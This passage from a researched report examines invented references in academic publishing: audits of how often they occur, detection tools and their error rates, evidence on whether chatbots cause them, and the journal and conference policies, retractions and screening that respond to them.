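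The new audit used the authors' original source files, but its first automated pass still found only five of the 13, in a list of 49 likely fabrications. Nine of the 13 mixed invented details with details of real papers, and two of these carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. A tool that only tests whether the identifier works would have accepted those two.

PDF errors are less of a threat to the larger audits. The Lancet team used structured references, and Sakai and colleagues checked their candidates by hand. Zhao and colleagues read some references from PDFs, but subtracting the earlier failure rate removes errors that stay constant over time.

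| Audit | Period | Fabricated, hallucinated or invalid references | Share of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 of 97.1 million | 0.004% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | 739 of 2.2 million | 0.03% |
| Denny and colleagues | 2021 to early 2026 | 30 of 113,588 | 0.03% |
| İlter | September 2025 to January 2026 | 13 of 9,012 | 0.14% |
| Zhao and colleagues | August 2025 | Estimated excess | 0.21% to 1.91% |

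The five audits use different definitions and cover different periods, so the table can't be used to rank the fields. In all five, the share of bad references is far below the rates in prompted tests, where chatbots often invented a quarter or more of their references. Authors evidently discard or never request most of the references chatbots would invent.

Most of the fabricated references in the Lancet audit were in papers that had only one or two. The 246 papers with three or more were 9% of the affected papers but had between 18% and 37% of the fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that the problem is concentrated among a few careless authors, because the growth they see is mainly in papers where unmatched references make up less than a tenth of the list. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references İlter found were in two papers, which suggests that the problem is concentrated,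 but the sample is too small to settle this.

This makes automatic detection harder, because a single flag is weak evidence. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a hallucinated reference in only 5% of the papers with one flag, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five detection tools in July 2026. They cite Emsley, among others, on references that look convincing but nobody can verify. They had checked the 104 test references, taken from three documents, by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems ranging from wrong DOIs to untraceable works. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33 bad ones. HalRef raised the most false alarms, flagging 53 of the 71 sound references, and still missed nine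 bad ones.

At those rates, RefChecker would flag about 20 of the 40 references in a faultless list. Three documents are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but an editor clearly couldn't reject a paper because of such a result without checking it.

### Whether chatbots are the cause

The timing is roughly consistent with chatbots being the cause. In the Lancet audit, the rate of invented references was flat throughout 2023 and rose sharply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point out that papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, which explains at most seven months of that lag. Preprint servers have no such delay, yet Zhao and colleagues find that the steepest rise there also began in mid-2024. Most of the lag must have another cause. Researchers may have taken time to start using chatbots for references. Zhao and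 colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which came later, made it easier to generate citations automatically.

Some bad references have nothing to do with chatbots. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, before the rate jumped to 1.61% in 2025. Errors unrelated to chatbots could therefore account for roughly half the 2025 rate. For example, the same wrong title for a real paper appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a website's citation button supplied it.

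Zhao and colleagues have better evidence than timing. On arXiv, papers whose abstracts show stronger linguistic signs of AI writing have more hallucinated citations, and subfields that use more AI have higher rates of them (a correlation of 0.44). These links are what one would expect if chatbots produced the references, but they don't prove it, because careless authors may be more likely both to use AI and to skip checking.

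The Lancet team could not establish the cause of the rise and suggested paper mills and changes in indexing as alternative explanations. Indexing changes could affect PubMed Central, but they can't explain a rise at computing conferences and on preprint servers. There is some evidence for paper mills, since the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as CRISPR diagnostics and gut bacteria. But Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) report in *Fake publications in biomedical science* that paper mills use AI to produce papers in large numbers, so a reference from a paper mill may still come from a chatbot.

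Direct evidence exists for only a few cases. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes the retraction that resulted when two researchers used Microsoft Copilot to convert a list of PubMed numbers into references and, as they admitted, never checked them. Topaz began his audit after a similar incident. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references, but an editor still found one that the chatbot had added.

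An author can also pick up an invented reference without using a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist, and other papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues find that such entries have multiplied since 2024. A Google Scholar entry therefore doesn't prove that a paper exists, and researchers should open the paper itself.

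## Journal rules, checks and retractions

### From a ban to disclosure

*Science* had already banned AI-generated text when Emsley wondered at the lack of calls for prohibition. Staiman, who runs a company that helps academics with their writing, quotes the ban in an early 2023 guest post, *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT*. Authors could not use text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and a violation would be "scientific misconduct no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works". *Science*, Elsevier and *Nature* all ruled that ChatGPT could not be an author. *JAMA* was more permissive than *Science* about its use, allowing help with writing if authors named the tool and described what it had done. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, also accepted AI tools if authors credited them.

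The rules Staiman quotes don't mention references. He complained that publishers had settled whether ChatGPT could be an author, a question few people were asking, but had left the rules for literature searches and other common uses unclear. He also thought a ban would be impossible to enforce and would make authors less open about using AI.

The permissive approach has become the norm. Most publishers now require authors to disclose AI use, though they differ on which uses must be disclosed, according to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* calls the use of LLMs "ubiquitous" and holds people responsible for the accuracy of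 anything they produce with AI. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, people must also ensure proper attribution, "including full citations". Failing to disclose AI use may sometimes count as misconduct under the same guidance.

ICMJE's main rule on references is a year older and applies whether or not the author used AI. According to ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), authors "should be able to attest that the references cited support the associated statement". They should also verify references against PubMed, another bibliographic source or the original works. A PubMed search can verify a reference but can't establish that it supports the statement. ICMJE says it has no authority to monitor or enforce the use of its recommendations.

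The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) says that reviewers, like authors, should read and verify what they cite. The JAMA Network now prohibits certain uses of AI but still holds authors responsible for all their content, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). COPE planned to open its June 2026 forum with a discussion of irrelevant, incorrect and fabricated citations, according to Academic Jobs' *COPE Forum June 2026 Focuses on Citation Integrity Questions* (2026).

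Publishers differ more in what they do when they find an invented reference. Springer Nature, which publishes Emsley's journal, told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the paper, or let the authors revise it if its conclusions still stand and there is no sign of wider misconduct. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues.

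There is no sign that Emsley influenced these rules. ICMJE does not cite him, and the *Science* ban came before his editorial.

### Penalties at arXiv and the AI conferences

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. According to the announcement, quoted by 404 Media, such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper". Examples include hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text.

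arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the details to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, but some will then have to submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction. All co-authors normally share responsibility, unless somebody listed them without their consent. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and punish the member responsible.

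A leftover chatbot remark is strong evidence that an author used a chatbot. An invented reference is weaker evidence, because the author may have copied it from another source. That author still failed to look up the cited paper, but this is a different offence from the one arXiv describes. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

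The Association for Computational Linguistics avoids this problem by penalizing the invented reference itself, "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". The programme chairs of ACL (2026) announced that they had rejected more than 100 already accepted papers. Reviewers had caught many other cases earlier, but the chairs found the ones in these papers only in the final versions, where software flagged suspicious citations and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the works did not exist. The authors can resubmit through the normal process.

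The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also rejected papers for hallucinated references. According to its blog, its 2026 rules require authors to disclose any LLM use and make them responsible for their contributions. A screening tool flagged citations in about 1,000 submissions. The chairs told Naddaf and Quill that they rejected every paper in which they found a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many.

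NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, was more lenient at first. The sarcastically titled blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes the conference's response to a finding that 1.1% of papers might have incorrect references because of LLMs. NeurIPS said this does not necessarily invalidate the papers' content, since an author may have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines for its evaluations and datasets track do require authors to verify citations.

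NeurIPS is right that one bad reference in the introduction doesn't change an experiment's results. arXiv is concerned that authors who didn't check their references may have skipped other checks too, which a reader usually can't find out. The NeurIPS defence is also much weaker for a review article, because the papers it cites are its evidence.

### Whether an invented reference is misconduct

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini base their proposal on the same distinction. In a March 2026 paper that Naddaf and Quill describe, they argue that citing nonexistent work is misconduct in reviews and bibliometric studies (statistical studies of publications) if the references serve as data that directly support the findings. This fits the US definition of fabrication, which Emsley paraphrased as making up data or results. By their argument, an invented reference in the background section of a laboratory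 study would not normally count as misconduct.

The US federal regulation for research funded by the Public Health Service also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and it excludes honest error. Someone who did not know that a chatbot could alter a reference list might plead honest error. This was more believable in early 2023 than it is now, when pasting in an unchecked list looks more like recklessness.

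Honest errors also happen without chatbots. Reference managers such as EndNote and Zotero sometimes import wrong details, especially from web pages, and Mendeley once had a bug that showed the same references for different browser tabs, according to another article in Times Higher Education. These faults usually cause citation errors, but an editor may be unable to tell a badly garbled real reference from an invented one.

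Howard Bauchner of Boston University takes a stricter view than Resnik and Hosseini. 李 and 梅 report that he argued, in a commentary published with the Lancet audit, that fabricating references is misconduct, that authors are responsible, and that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference.

The Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* goes further still. In a statement of 10 October 2026, which 岳 (2026) describes in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, it calls forged references serious misconduct and includes four practices under that heading:

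- inventing works or their bibliographic details
- citing a real work for something it does not contain, in order to support an argument
- padding the list with works the author has not read
- presenting a second-hand citation as a direct one, or altering details of the source

Only the first of these four practices involves works that don't exist, and authors could do all four without a chatbot. If a submitted paper has forged references, the journal rejects it and adds its authors to a database of dishonest authors. If it has already accepted the paper, it cancels the acceptance, or retracts the paper if it has been published. All the authors may then be banned from the society's journals for three to five years, or permanently, and the journal may inform their employers and funders. These penalties are much harsher than arXiv's one-year ban. They are also harder to justify for co-authors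 who had no part in the reference list, and the reported rules do not exempt them.

Two days later the Chinese history journal *Shilin* (史林) banned the forging of sources, explicitly including the direct use of unverified AI-generated references. Under that rule, an editor does not have to show that the author meant to deceive.

### Three retractions and a correction

In July 2026, *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain over references that Microsoft Copilot had formatted from PubMed numbers. The journal had published the commentary in September 2025. According to 李 and 梅, most of its dozen or more references could not be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure, which broke a separate *PNAS* rule.

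This closely resembles the innocent explanation NeurIPS offered. The authors apparently started with identifiers for real papers, and the errors entered during formatting. An ordinary reference manager can look up a PubMed number and copy the record, so the task did not need an LLM. The authors did not compare the finished list with the original numbers, which would have exposed the problem, and reviewers and editors did not catch it either.

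Having a senior co-author did not prevent the error in the Hong Kong case. *China Population and Development Studies*, a Springer Nature journal, retracted "Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong" in December 2025, two months after publishing it, because AI had invented some of the references. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was a professor there. According to 李 and 梅, the professor asked for the retraction and resigned as associate dean, and the university said the student would go through its disciplinary procedure. Zhao and colleagues found fewer hallucinated citations in papers by larger teams, but an extra author helps only if they check the references.

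The *Journal of Medical Ethics* paper had one author, a high school student, so there was no co-author to check the references. According to the retraction notice of 28 May 2026, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026), the student had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified them before submission. The journal could not rely on the peer review either, because it found "evidence of peer review manipulation", which its publisher declined to explain.

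That manipulation might have been reason enough to retract the paper. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the Association of Learned and Professional Society Publishers, describes retraction guidance updated in 2025 that allows editors to retract a paper when "the peer review or publication process was compromised".

Journals do not always retract papers that contain fabricated references. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he wrote in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the citation came from an LLM suggestion and entered the draft by accident. In March 2026 the journal corrected the reference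 to cite the preprint.

The different outcomes are reasonable. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, says the publisher corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose and show that the rest is reliable. The dental paper had one corrupted reference to a real paper. The *PNAS* authors could also explain their error, but it had ruined most of their reference list.

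### Screening before review

Several organizations now use software to look for invented references before publication. Naddaf and Quill describe most of these checks, and ACL and arXiv have explained their own.

| Organization | When it checks | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontiers | At submission | In-house AI tool |
| IOP Publishing | At submission | Tool from the company Grounded AI |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | At submission | Plagiarism software, then the editor |
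| ICLR 2026 | After submission | Tool from the company GPTZero, then manual checks |
| ACL 2026 | During review and after acceptance | Reviewers, then software and human experts |
| arXiv | Before and after posting | Detection software, then readers' complaints |

The *Science* journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools for checking references, according to 李 and 梅, who don't say when the journals use them. A *Science* spokesperson said the group had found no false references in its published papers. PLOS was still exploring its options.

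Journals that screen submissions find many with fake references. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and she does not let their authors resubmit them. One month at one journal can't give a general rate, but a quarter is far above the share of affected papers in any audit of published work. Frontiers flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, a figure that includes irrelevant and retracted references as well as false alarms.

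Grounded AI's chief executive, Joe Shockman, says its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, and he infers that publishers catch a large share. Zhao and colleagues, however, estimate that 85% of hallucinated references in preprints remained after publication. Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues looked only at preprints that journals eventually published, while Shockman's submissions include papers that journals reject, perhaps for other reasons. Journals may keep out many invented references by rejecting bad papers and still miss most of those in the papers they accept.

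Checks at large publishers miss some fabricated references. Naddaf and Quill's team sampled more than 4,000 publications issued in 2025 by Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. All five say they check references during screening and editing, yet each had more than five publications with references that the team could not validate.

Authors are in the best position to prevent fabricated references because they know where each reference came from and should have read the work. A clear duty to verify references is not enough, since ICMJE had spelled one out eight months before *PNAS* and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the papers they later retracted. Penalties give authors a reason to check, but they come late, if at all. Publishers had left almost all the affected papers in the Lancet audit uncorrected.

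Practical Neurology reports that the Lancet team recommends automatic checks before peer review. Early checks also save work. ACL's reviewers and chairs had already assessed the 100 or so papers they later threw out, and some authors may have booked travel.

The main drawback of screening tools is the manual checking they require. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for ICLR and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for people to examine. False alarms may also affect some authors more than others. Of the 100 most suspicious publications that *Nature* checked by hand, 22 had suspect references that all proved genuine, and 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. A journal should therefore ask the author for a copy of the cited work or a working link to it before rejecting a paper over a flagged reference. Sigurðsson says the tools also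 become outdated quickly because AI models change and authors adapt to the checks.

The evidence favours both screening every submission for works that don't exist and holding authors responsible for the whole reference list. If journals relied on screening alone, a careless author whose reference failed the check could replace it with a real paper on roughly the same subject without reading it. The new reference would pass, leaving an unsupported citation, which is harder to find than a fabricated one.
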